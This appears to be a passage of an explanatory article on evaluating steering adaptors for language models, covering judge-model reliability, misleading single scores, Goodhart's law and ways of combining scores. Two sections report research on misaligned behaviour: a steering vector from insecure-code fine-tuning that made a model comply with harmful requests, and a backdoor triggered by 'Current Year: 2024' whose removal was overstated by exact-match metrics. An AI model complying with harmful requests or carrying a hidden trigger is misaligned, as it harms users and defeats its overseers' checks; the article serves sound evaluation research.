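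Ten corrupted answers are too few to test a judge. If the judge detects 8 of 10, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 49% to 94%. If it detects 40 of 50, the interval narrows to between about 67% and 89%. The evaluator can get more broken answers by including high steering strengths in the sample, and can make off-topic answers even more easily by pairing good summaries with the wrong articles.

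Results for each class also show where a judge and a person disagree. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to sort a damaged model's wrong answers into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, and other. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 39 of 50 answers (78%), with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed on 37 of the 40 answers for which both chose one of the first two labels, so most of the disagreements involved the vague third category.

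### Agreement with people in steering studies

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B labelled steered answers as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. A human annotator labelled 102 of the same answers and agreed with the judge on 94% of them.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.91 |
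| Related to the target concept | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Corrupted | 0.98 | 0.96 |

About half of these answers were corrupted, so a judge that never reported corruption would have done very badly. But the researchers chose part of the sample to balance the judge's labels, and recall measured on such a sample can be higher than the judge's recall on a set of mostly normal answers. The published figures imply that the judge labeled roughly 25 answers normal and the annotator considered about two of those corrupted.

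Suppose the same judge labels 1,000 new answers, 950 as normal and 50 as corrupted. If 2 in every 25 "normal" answers are corrupted, the judge has missed 76 corrupted answers and correctly found 49. Its recall is then 39%, not 96%. Two missed answers are too few to establish the share of "normal" answers that are corrupted, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. To measure it properly, people need to read a few hundred of the answers the judge passed.

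In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) checked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo judge against their own ratings of about 1,200 texts. The texts came from steered, fine-tuned and prompted models, and the raters didn't know which kind of model had produced each one. All scores were 0, 1 or 2. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts a two-point disagreement as twice as serious as a one-point disagreement.

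| Criterion | Same score from judge and person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | 84% | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 85% | 0.62 |
| Following the instruction | 69% | 0.46 |

The percentages for concept and fluency are almost equal, but kappa is much lower for fluency. The fluency scores must have varied less, which would make the judge and the people more likely to give the same or a similar score by chance.

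On the instruction-following criterion, much of the disagreement came from 176 texts that the raters scored 1 and the judge scored 2. Many resembled a response to "Explain a belief" that defined the word "belief" instead of explaining one. The judge accepted this as a direct answer, while the raters thought it missed the point. An example in the rubric could settle such cases. The raters' average kappa with one another, across the criteria, was 0.82 on the 30 texts they all scored, so disagreement among them seems unlikely to explain the 0.46.

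In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-nano to classify answers as under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered. On a random sample of 600 answers, its labels agreed more closely with those of human annotators (kappa 0.83) than with those of the more capable GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.74), so agreement with a stronger model can't replace a check against human labels.

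### When the instructions are at fault

A judge can follow its instructions exactly and still give a misleading score. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether steered text expressed a concept such as evil, with instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. As steering strength increased on a small Gemma model, the measured share of evil answers rose, dipped and then rose again.

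The researchers read the answers and found that the early rise came from loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". They rewrote the prompt to require malicious harm or cruelty as the dominant meaning, and added examples of sorrow and winter imagery that should not count. This removed most of the early rise. With the first prompt, an evaluator might have chosen a low steering strength that made the model gloomy rather than evil.

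The judge must also reject gibberish under the new prompt, so damaged text can now lower the efficacy score. This is reasonable, but it means efficacy and coherence are no longer fully separate measures.

For the cheerful adaptor, the rubric should include near misses, such as a polite answer or a gloomy report that quotes someone as being "happy to talk". The evaluator should write these examples before seeing the final results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep adjusting the prompt until their preferred adaptor scores best.

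The paper also compared four judge models. Three instruction-tuned models gave similar curves, while a small base model was unreliable. Agreement between judges can't validate the prompt, because even competent judges will make the same mistake if they are given the same loose definition.

### Comparing two judges

A second judge from another model family shows which results depend on the choice of judge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 72 steering conditions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84, but Gemini's average was 0.40 and GPT's was 0.22.

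Measured agreement depends on whether the statistic counts this gap. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.23 on the raw scores. It rose to 0.85 when the researchers subtracted each judge's average and divided by that judge's standard deviation. They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 as a measure of absolute agreement. But applying the formula for consistency to their published test statistic of 8.02 gives the same figure, (8.02 − 1) ÷ (8.02 + 1) = 0.78, and that formula ignores a constant gap between judges.

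The two judges ranked the conditions similarly but gave them different scores. If a rule accepted any adaptor scoring above 0.30, the average condition would pass with Gemini's scores and fail with GPT's. Each judge scored the concept and coherence in the same call, and the study had no human labels, so a shared error or halo effect could have raised their agreement.

Robertson and colleagues found a similar gap when three judge models scored the same answers from steered Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B gave an average concept score of 59.2, compared with 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The highest scores came from the judge in the same family as the steered model, but this doesn't prove a bias towards that family, because the judge may give high scores to any model's answers.

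A judge may give its own model family's answers higher scores because of favouritism or because it scores all answers leniently. To separate these explanations, both judges have to score answers from two model families. Suppose the Gemma judge scores Gemma's answers 11 points higher than the GPT judge does, but Llama's answers only 3 points higher. The extra 8 points suggest favouritism, provided that human ratings don't show the same difference. Favouritism can matter even when every adaptor steers the same model, because the judge may give the highest scores to the adaptor that changes the model's usual style least.

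The judges agreed about which settings made the text incoherent, but much less about which of the good settings was best. For every pair of judges, the correlation between average coherence scores was 0.97, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the settings, was between 0.52 and 0.76. The researchers point out that many settings scored between 90 and 100, which makes their order unstable. An evaluator will usually be choosing between settings in that range.

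The best of the 39 settings was the same under all three judges for 9 of the 20 concepts, and different under each judge for 4. The scores of these best settings were still strongly correlated between judges, so the study's conclusions about which concepts are hard to steer probably don't depend on which judge is used.

### Predicting the score from inside the model

Jafari and colleagues also tested whether signals inside the steered model could predict the judges' scores, which would offer a way to detect failures without a judge. One signal comes from entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. The exponential of entropy, like perplexity, can be read as a number of equally likely choices for the next token. It is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain, as it may be when it repeats text in a loop.

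High entropy alone is ambiguous, because the model may be spreading probability over several good next words or over words that don't fit the text. The researchers therefore added a signal based on KL divergence. They converted the activation and the steering vector into next-token probabilities, then measured how much closer steering moved the activation's distribution to the steering vector's. When entropy rose in their examples, steering worked well if the distributions also moved closer and poorly if they didn't.

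A statistical model trained on these signals explained 47% of the variation in GPT's scores and 54% in Gemini's, on conditions excluded from its training. The score was the product of concept expression and coherence. However, the inputs also included the steering strength, which could predict part of the score by itself, and the experiment covered only nine concepts and texts of 30 tokens. Because the model was trained to predict the judges' scores, its predictions also reflect the judges' errors. Such signals might provide a useful warning during live use, but they can't validate a judge.

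### Errors that favour one adaptor

The evidence that judge models are reliable is strongest when they rank clearly different methods. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, for instance, human ratings of 296 answers gave the same ranking as the judge. The evidence is much weaker when judges are used to apply fixed thresholds or detect small differences in fluency.

If the judge makes the same errors in every condition, the evaluator can correct for them. Judge B in the constructed table finds 80% of corrupted answers and wrongly flags 5.3% of normal ones. The true share of corrupted answers is then approximately

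(share flagged − 5.3%) ÷ (80% − 5.3%)

If the judge flags 9% of unsteered answers and 20% of steered ones, the corrected shares are about 5% and 20%.

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the steered answers as corrupted and catches 80% of the answers that really are corrupted, but also wrongly flags 15% of normal cheerful answers because it treats exclamation marks as a sign of confusion. The corrected share of corrupted steered answers is then (20% − 15%) ÷ (80% − 15%), or about 8%. Most of the apparent corruption would come from the judge wrongly flagging the requested style. The human-labelled sample therefore needs enough normal and corrupted answers from every adaptor to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each one.

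## How a single score misleads

Checking the judge reduces errors in its scores, but a useless answer can still get full marks on one measure. Applying all the measures to a few very different answers to the same prompt helps show where each one fails.

### Six answers to one prompt

Suppose the news site's model receives this prompt:

> The tile factory in Easterby will close on 30 June with the loss of 240 jobs. Each worker will receive £2,000. In two sentences, tell our readers when the factory closes and what the payments will cost in total.

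Here are six constructed answers with the cheerful adaptor running. The site would want to publish only the well-steered one.

| Type | Answer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | "Easterby's tile factory will close on 30 June. The payments to workers will cost £480,000 in total." |
| Well steered | "Help is on its way for the workers when Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June! They will share a welcome £480,000." |
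| Loop | "Wonderful news, wonderful news, wonderful news", and so on up to the length limit. |
| Off the question | "Easterby is a delightful place for a day out! Pack a picnic and enjoy the sunshine by the river." |
| Invented fact | "Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June, but happily nobody will lose their job! The workers will share a welcome £480,000." |
| Wrong sum | "Help is on its way for the workers when Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June! They will share a welcome £48,000." |

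The site marks each answer as a pass or a fail on each measure, using the following rules. The limits for perplexity and for embedding similarity to the unchanged answer are just loose enough for the well-steered answer to pass. Coherence requires only that the English is readable and its parts fit together, and relevance requires that the answer attempts what the prompt asked. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contradicts a statement in the prompt, but the calculation is judged under task accuracy, which requires the figure £480,000. Efficacy requires a cheerful tone.

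| Measure | Unchanged | Well steered | Loop | Off the question | Invented fact | Wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Embedding similarity | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Coherence | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Relevance | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Faithfulness | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
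| Task accuracy | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Efficacy | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The perplexity row is based on the assumption that the other cheerful answers are about as predictable as the well-steered one. The looping answer passes on perplexity because repetition lowers it, and passes on faithfulness because it contains no claim that could contradict the prompt.

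Real judges can give a looping answer a passing score for efficacy. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a Gemma model steered hard towards corrigibility began repeating "What's gonna be even better?" The judge gave that answer 3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, and 0 for fluency.

### The smallest set that separates them

A measure can't distinguish two answers that have the same mark in its row. The six answers make 15 pairs, and perplexity distinguishes none of them. Coherence distinguishes only the loop from the other five answers, faithfulness only the answer with the invented fact, and efficacy only the unchanged answer. Each of these three measures therefore fails to distinguish 10 of the pairs.

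Relevance and embedding similarity each fail to separate seven pairs of answers. Neither separates the loop from the day out, or any of the other four answers from one another. Task accuracy does best, leaving six pairs unseparated, but it groups the invented fact with the well-steered answer.

The underlying numbers don't help much within a group. The well-steered answer and the wrong sum, for example, will have nearly equal similarity scores.

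Four measures are indispensable, because each is the only one that separates a particular pair:

| Pair | Only measure that separates it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged and well steered | Efficacy |
| Invented fact and well steered | Faithfulness |
| Wrong sum and well steered | Task accuracy |
| Loop and off the question | Coherence |

These four measures alone can't distinguish the day out from the wrong sum, because both fail only on accuracy. Adding relevance separates them, so the smallest sufficient set has five measures. Embedding similarity could replace relevance in this table, but it would work poorly on prompts where good answers vary a lot.

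Four measures are enough if accuracy is scored as right, wrong or no usable answer. Those three outcomes separate the answer about the day out, which gives no total, from the answer with the wrong sum. This scoring works only for prompts with a known answer.

Deciding which answers to accept doesn't require every measure. Efficacy, faithfulness and accuracy together are enough to rule out every answer except the well-steered one. For a summary that involves no arithmetic, relevance can replace accuracy, since it rules out the looping answer and the one about a day out. The other measures help diagnose what went wrong.

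These results depend on how the measures are defined. If the person checking faithfulness also checks the arithmetic, the wrong sum fails on faithfulness too, and the set no longer needs to include relevance. If the coherence rubric also covers relevance, the loop and the day out get the same marks on all seven measures, so no combination of measures can separate them.

An evaluator can score a set of constructed answers like this with the real measures before testing any adaptor. Xenos and colleagues included two such checks in their ratings. One answer repeated the same sentence three times and had to score 0 for fluency, and an unsteered answer on an unrelated subject had to score 0 for the target concept.

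### One low rate, two opposite causes

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the same low score came from harmless answers at one steering strength and from collapsed text at another. Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether a steering vector from one narrow task could make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts, and added that average to the original model's activations.

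The steered model then responded to 313 harmful requests. The misaligned rate is the share of all 313 answers that both complied with the request and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

The rate was 0.3% at strength 1, rose to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and 0% at strength 5. Strength 5 has the lowest rate, but the number of coherent answers shows that it is not the safest setting. The last row of the table is a control that used a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code, applied to different layers from the others.

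| Steering vector | Strength | Coherent answers, out of 313 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From insecure code | 1 | 313 | 1 |
| From insecure code | 3 | 63 | 40 |
| From insecure code | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| From secure code | 3 | 313 | 0 |

At strength 1, the steering was too weak to change the model's behaviour much, and the model still gave coherent answers that were almost never harmful. At strength 5, the model could hardly write. The outputs that Cao and colleagues print from the higher strengths are formatting markers with almost no text. The control also scored 0%, but all of its answers were coherent, so only the control's 0% is evidence of safe behaviour.

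The fall between strengths 2.5 and 3 is also misleading, because 40 of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3 (63%) were misaligned. At strength 5, only four answers were coherent, too few to estimate this percentage reliably. Even if half of all coherent answers at that strength were misaligned, a sample of four would contain no misaligned answers one time in 16.

A high rate is easy to interpret because the coherence condition keeps gibberish from raising it, but a low rate is ambiguous, as Cao and colleagues warn. Their coherence score also covers relevance to the question, so some failures at strength 3 may have been readable but off-topic answers. This hardly matters at strength 5, because the average coherence score there was 4.3.

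### A backdoor that seemed to be gone

Attempts to remove a backdoor can look successful for a similar reason. In one set of experiments, small Qwen and Llama 2 models learned to answer every prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with the same refusal sentence. The usual measure of a repair's success is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that still produce exactly that sentence.

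A re-evaluation tested two repairs on 256 new prompts. One switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other uses activation steering, building a vector from those heads' activations and subtracting it at one layer. A judge model sorted the answers into good, strange (mostly right, with something irrelevant or a small slip), wrong and refused.

| Repair | Success by the exact sentence | Success after sorting the answers |
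|---|---|---|
| Heads switched off, Llama 2 | about 30% | about 1% |
| Vector subtracted, Qwen | 75% | 28% |
| Vector subtracted, Llama 2 | 95% | 46% |

With the heads switched off, Llama 2 mostly replaced the fixed sentence with other refusals. Many began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and the exact-match metric counted each of these as a success.

For the subtracted vector, the new figure is the share of good answers after the repair divided by the share when the trigger is absent. On Llama 2, this is 30.5% ÷ 65.6%, or 46%. On Qwen, it is 20.7% ÷ 73.8%, or 28%. This way, questions that the model would have answered badly anyway don't count against the repair.

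The choice of measure also changed which setting looked best. When refusals were counted by matching the exact sentence, layer 20 looked like the best layer for subtracting the vector from Llama 2. But 69.5% of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which wasn't counted because it lacks the words "I am". Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. The 46% in the table comes from the layer with the most good answers. A developer who relied on the exact match and chose layer 20 would have recovered only about 5%.

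Switching off heads also made both models refuse some ordinary prompts without the trigger. Qwen began refusing them with fewer heads switched off than it took to weaken the backdoor meaningfully. The attack success rate doesn't measure these refusals because it uses only prompts with the trigger.

The sorting seems reliable enough to support such large differences. One person labelled 280 answers and disagreed with the judge on 24. A second review attributed 13 of those disagreements to errors by the judge and 11 to errors by the person, although seeing the judge's reasoning may have influenced that verdict. The experiments covered one kind of backdoor in two models with 7 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ for other backdoors or models.

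The problem with attack success rates extends beyond backdoors. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they should.

### Selecting on a flawed score

A score that misses one kind of failure does the most harm when a developer uses it to choose between adaptors. The table compares four invented adaptors that each answer 100 prompts like the one about the factory. The upper rows count the six types of answer, and the lower rows are calculated from the pass and fail marks.

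| | Adaptor A | Adaptor B | Adaptor C | Adaptor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Well steered | 15 | 65 | 30 | 40 |
| Loop | 0 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Off the question | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented fact | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong sum | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Passes on efficacy | 20 | 80 | 98 | 97 |
| Passes on coherence | 100 | 98 | 60 | 99 |
| Passes on relevance | 99 | 95 | 50 | 93 |
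| Passes on faithfulness | 98 | 95 | 90 | 60 |
| Passes on task accuracy | 97 | 90 | 42 | 83 |

Adaptor B gives by far the most publishable answers but doesn't come first on any measure. C has the highest efficacy but produces 40 loops, and A, which mostly does nothing, comes first on every other measure. A common compromise is to choose the adaptor with the highest efficacy among those that reach some level of coherence. With a threshold of 90, that rule selects D, which invents a fact in 40 answers out of 100.

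Among Yang and colleagues' methods, the fixed prompt raised efficacy the most on the larger Gemma model with English prompts, by 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also ranked first on fluency, so a developer who checked both scores might be satisfied. But relevance fell by 0.51 points, probably because the instruction required the concept even if "it does not make sense".

When the same methods are ranked by relevance, AUSteer, an adaptor that steers selected components of the model, comes first and the random control comes second. AUSteer's answers lost no relevance, but they showed no more of the target property than unsteered answers.

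This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two are especially relevant here. The first is that the score correlates imperfectly with what it is meant to measure, so part of the highest-scoring adaptor's lead usually comes from errors in the score. The second is that selecting for extreme scores reaches cases where the correlation no longer holds. For example, more cheerful words generally mean a more cheerful summary when steering is gentle, but at high strengths they may mean that the model is repeating the same text in a loop.

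Imperfect correlation between a score and true quality is often tolerable on its own. Suppose the true quality of 20 adaptors has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. The top-scoring adaptor will score about 26 points above average, and its true quality will be about 13 points above average. Choosing by true quality would yield an adaptor about 19 points above average, so choosing by the flawed score still achieves roughly 70% of the possible gain.

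If the comparison also includes an adaptor whose quality is 20 points below average but whose loops raise its score by 60, that adaptor scores 40 points above average and will usually win. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the law has only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. An evaluator therefore needs to know how large the score's worst errors are, which a good average correlation with human ratings doesn't reveal.

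Steering studies often choose their settings using one or two scores. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text, chose its layers and strengths by how often answers included a request for clarification or a list of possibilities. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the compromise rule for 36 writing styles. For each style, they considered the settings with an average coherence of at least 75 and took the one that expressed the style most strongly.

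The search compared up to about 20 settings on five questions each, so some of the winning settings probably scored well partly by luck. When the chosen vectors were applied to summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, though a few became stronger. A different judge also scored these tasks on a different scale, so the change of task may not explain all of the difference.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength by its control score alone, then kept it fixed while they measured general ability and resistance to changed prompts. On questions about hallucination, contrastive activation addition raised Llama 2 7B's control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role instruction to the prompt lowered it to 0.67. Two other methods lowered general ability more consistently. All the tests were multiple choice, so they could not have detected loops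 or other damage to written answers.

Using several measures may help, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests, because independent errors partly cancel, but any blind spots the measures share will remain. The answer with the invented fact scores well on perplexity, embedding similarity, coherence and relevance, so it would also score well on an average of the four.

### When one score is enough

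A single score is easiest to justify as a way to decide, with little compute, what to test properly. *Sweep Less, Steer More* studied a score called d′, which measures how cleanly two groups of training examples separate along the steering direction. It is the distance between the groups' averages divided by their typical spread. For example, if cheerful examples average 4 along the direction, gloomy ones average −2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ is 6 ÷ 2, or 3. Building the steering vector already produces the activations needed to calculate d′, so the score requires no extra runs of the model.

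The paper used d′ to choose which layer to steer. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour. With open-ended answers and vectors averaged over whole responses, testing only the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. Testing the top three took 15 runs and achieved a median of 100%.

The shortcut sometimes failed. For steering Llama towards a survival instinct, the best of the three layers scored 0.50, while the best layer overall scored 0.76. For vectors built from only the last token of each response, the top layer had a median of 33%.

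Such errors are acceptable in screening, because missing a layer makes steering somewhat less effective, and the evaluator still tests the answers from the remaining layers. In the paper, this test rejected any setting where four or more of 32 answers failed a fluency check. Repetition in the answers can't raise d′, because d′ is computed from the training examples.

The paper also tested whether a finished answer's position along the steering direction could be used to tell if steering had worked. In multiple-choice tests, the measure was almost perfectly reliable for three of the five behaviours and near chance for the other two. It was inconsistent for open-ended text.

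One score can also be enough for a narrow use with one known risk. Suppose the news site has an adaptor that stops its model from filing too many stories under "crime", and the site's software rejects any reply that isn't one of ten section names. An accepted reply can't contain a loop, a digression or an invented fact, so accuracy on stories that editors have already filed covers nearly everything that could go wrong. If the site leaves the adaptor on while the model writes summaries, those failures become possible, and filing accuracy doesn't measure them.

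A single score is also reasonable for monitoring an adaptor that has passed a full evaluation. A sudden rise in repeated phrases, for example, may mean that users have started sending a new kind of prompt, although a steady score doesn't rule out other changes. Nobody is choosing between adaptors at this stage, so there is no risk of picking one because it has faults the score doesn't measure.

If a developer selects on one score, reading 50 randomly chosen answers from the winner is an easy safeguard. If one answer in ten has a fault that the score misses, the chance that none of the 50 contains it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a fault in one answer in 50, the chance of seeing none is 36%, so a rare but serious error needs its own test. Whoever reads the answers also needs the prompt and the source, because an invented fact or a wrong sum can look normal without them.

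## Combining the scores and comparing adaptors

An evaluator who has measured efficacy and every side effect still has to choose one adaptor at one strength. Studies do this by merging the scores into one number, setting a minimum for each score, or plotting side effects against efficacy. Evaluators with identical scores can choose different adaptors if they use different methods.

### Means and products

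Suppose that two adaptors have the average scores below, on scales from 0 to 1. Soundness stands for everything that steering should leave alone.

| | Efficacy | Soundness | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptor | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Forceful adaptor | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Mild adaptor | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The harmonic mean of two scores is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the forceful adaptor, it is 2 ÷ (1/0.90 + 1/0.40), or 0.55.

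With the arithmetic mean, high efficacy can make up for damage. The forceful adaptor ranks first because its extra 0.35 of efficacy outweighs its 0.20 deficit in soundness, and doing nothing scores 0.50. The product and the harmonic mean both drop to 0 when either score does, so doing nothing scores 0 under both. They still rank the two adaptors differently, because the harmonic mean depends more heavily on the lower score. Each rule sets its own tradeoff between cheerfulness and damage, and there is no reason to expect any of these tradeoffs to suit the news site.

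In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) presented a method for building a steering vector that strengthens one feature of a sparse autoencoder and disturbs the others as little as possible. They steered a small Gemma 2 model towards nine topics, such as London and weddings. A judge model rated 256 short texts at each strength for topic and coherence, and they multiplied the average topic score by the average coherence score. At its best strength, their method averaged 0.36 over the nine topics, compared with 0.22 for a difference in means and 0.13 for adding the autoencoder's features directly.

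A product of 0.36 could mean 0.6 for both scores, or 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other. The product can also make an adaptor look worse than it is. In the plots for London and weddings, the unsteered model's coherence was only 0.64, so an adaptor with a perfect topic score and no effect on coherence would have scored 0.64. Beyond the best steering strength, the product can fall for different reasons. For London, the topic score kept rising to more than 0.9, so only the loss of coherence could lower the product. For weddings, the topic score itself peaked at about 0.75 and then fell.

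### The AxBench score

The harmonic mean became common through AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had a judge model give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the target concept, for relation to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with full marks scores 2. One score of 1 lowers the result to 1.5, two lower it to 1.2, and three lower it to 1.

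AxBench tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. It used half of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept. A tailored prompt scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.54 for ReFT-r1, the trained adaptor the paper introduced, and 0.24 for the difference in means.

Very different sets of answers can produce the same average. The 0.24, for example, could come from 12% perfect answers and 88% zeros, or from 24% mediocre answers and 76% zeros. A zero is also ambiguous, because both gibberish and a good answer that ignores the concept score 0. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the larger Gemma, AUSteer changed almost nothing, and its overall score was 0.01 below the unsteered model's. StepODESteer, which moves activations along the gradient of a learned function, lost 0.35 points of fluency and 0.22 of relevance, yet its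 overall score rose by 0.05. StepODESteer therefore ranks above AUSteer despite damaging the text, though neither adaptor is useful.

### Combine first, then average

The order of the two calculations matters, as Krishna and colleagues found when they combined scores for style transfer. Suppose that half of an adaptor's answers score (2, 0, 2) for concept, relevance and fluency, and the other half score (0, 2, 2). The averages are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is

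3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.2

If the evaluator combines the scores for each answer first, every answer gets 0, and so does the adaptor. A score of 0 is right because no answer both shows the concept and addresses the instruction.

Yang and colleagues also combine each answer's scores before averaging across answers. Chalnev and colleagues instead multiplied the average scores, so a mix of gibberish about London and coherent texts about something else could earn credit.

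Combining the scores within each answer doesn't show how quality varies between answers. An adaptor whose answers all score (1, 1, 1) averages 1, and so does one that writes perfect answers half the time and gibberish the other half. The site could filter out the gibberish, but it could do little about answers that are all slightly awkward and slightly off the point. Reporting the share of answers that score 0 on each measure distinguishes the two adaptors.

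### Setting a minimum

A threshold stops efficacy from paying for severe damage, but the choice of threshold can decide the winner. Subbiah and colleagues required an average coherence of 75 when they tuned their vectors, and noted that earlier work had generally used 50. In one experiment, they steered a Llama model towards two writing styles at once and compared five ways of combining the vectors:

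| Way of combining the two vectors | Average style score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between them, then add | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Apply them at different layers | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Give them equal lengths and average, layer 20 | 49.2 | 87.6 |
| Give them equal lengths and average, layer 16 | 46.2 | 94.5 |

An evaluator who wanted the strongest style with a coherence of at least 50 would choose the top row. With a minimum of 75, they would choose equal lengths at layer 20, and with a minimum of 90, equal lengths at layer 16. The style scores have standard errors of about 4 points, so their order could be partly due to chance, but the differences in coherence are much too large to be explained by chance.

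A threshold also treats all scores above it alike. On a Qwen model, two of the settings passed the minimum of 75, one with a coherence of 75.9 and the other with 97.0. The rule selects the first because its style score was higher, at 56.4 compared with 36.5. That may be the right choice, but the rule would also select the first if its style score were only one point higher. The 75.9 also has a standard error of 3.5, so the true average may well be below the minimum.

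Ding and colleagues built FaithSteer-BENCH, which appeared in March 2026, entirely from thresholds. An adaptor has to pass three gates at one fixed strength:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15. Accuracy has risen by at least 5 points, and the results vary little. |
| General ability | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks has fallen by no more than 2 points. |
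| Robustness | In the worst of six changed conditions, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its probability. |

Since an adaptor must pass every gate, a large gain in control can't make up for lost ability. Using the score from the worst condition also prevents good results in five easy conditions from obscuring a collapse in another. In a summary for refusal behaviour, which covered two steering methods on four models, all eight combinations failed on control, so none passed all three gates.

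The pass or fail verdicts are less informative than the probabilities behind them. On a Llama 2 model, contrastive activation addition raised the target probability from 0.65 to 0.77, which is high but too small an increase to pass. On Gemma 7B, it raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.58, which is a large enough increase but still too low. Both fail the gate, although the Llama 2 model needed little steering and Gemma 7B needed more. A model that starts above 0.85 can't pass, because its probability can't rise by the required 0.15.

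The robustness gate produced a stranger result. One of the changed conditions encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

| | Llama 2 13B, inference-time intervention | Gemma 7B, contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability, steered | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Same, with the question encoded | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Share kept, average of six conditions | 98% | 95% |
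| Share kept, worst condition | 65% | 83% |
| Robustness gate | Fail | Pass |

The questions had two options, so guessing would give 0.50, and neither model did better than that on the encoded questions. Gemma passed the gate only because it started with less control. Any limit on a ratio has this weakness, which setting a minimum probability under each condition would avoid.

Ding and colleagues chose their limits from the range of results on development data and applied the same limits to every task. This makes methods comparable, but the limits can't reflect what is acceptable in a particular product.

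### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve lets the evaluator compare adaptors without deciding in advance how to weigh efficacy against side effects. The evaluator runs each adaptor at several strengths and plots efficacy on the horizontal axis and a side effect on the vertical axis. At a given efficacy, the adaptor with the lower curve has the smaller side effect.

Comparing adaptors at the same strength would be meaningless, because each method has its own scale. In Yang and colleagues' study, the strengths that gave the best overall scores on the smaller Gemma included 2 for one adaptor, 14 for another and 140 for a third. Comparing each adaptor at its own best strength is also unreliable, because they then differ in both efficacy and damage.

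If one adaptor has higher efficacy and smaller side effects than another, it dominates the other, and an evaluator who cares only about those two measures can choose it without deciding how to weight them. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered relevance for every method, while at the earlier layers efficacy rose and then fell. Once efficacy is falling, extra strength makes both measures worse, so the evaluator can ignore those strengths. Of the steering methods they plotted, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given level of relevance. This is stronger evidence for ReFT-r1 than its lead in average score, because it doesn't depend on how relevance is weighted.

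Curves take more runs than a single test, and each one shows only one side effect. A prompt usually has no strength to adjust, so it appears as a single point. If evaluators save space by combining several side effects on the vertical axis, they again have to decide how to weight the individual effects.

### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

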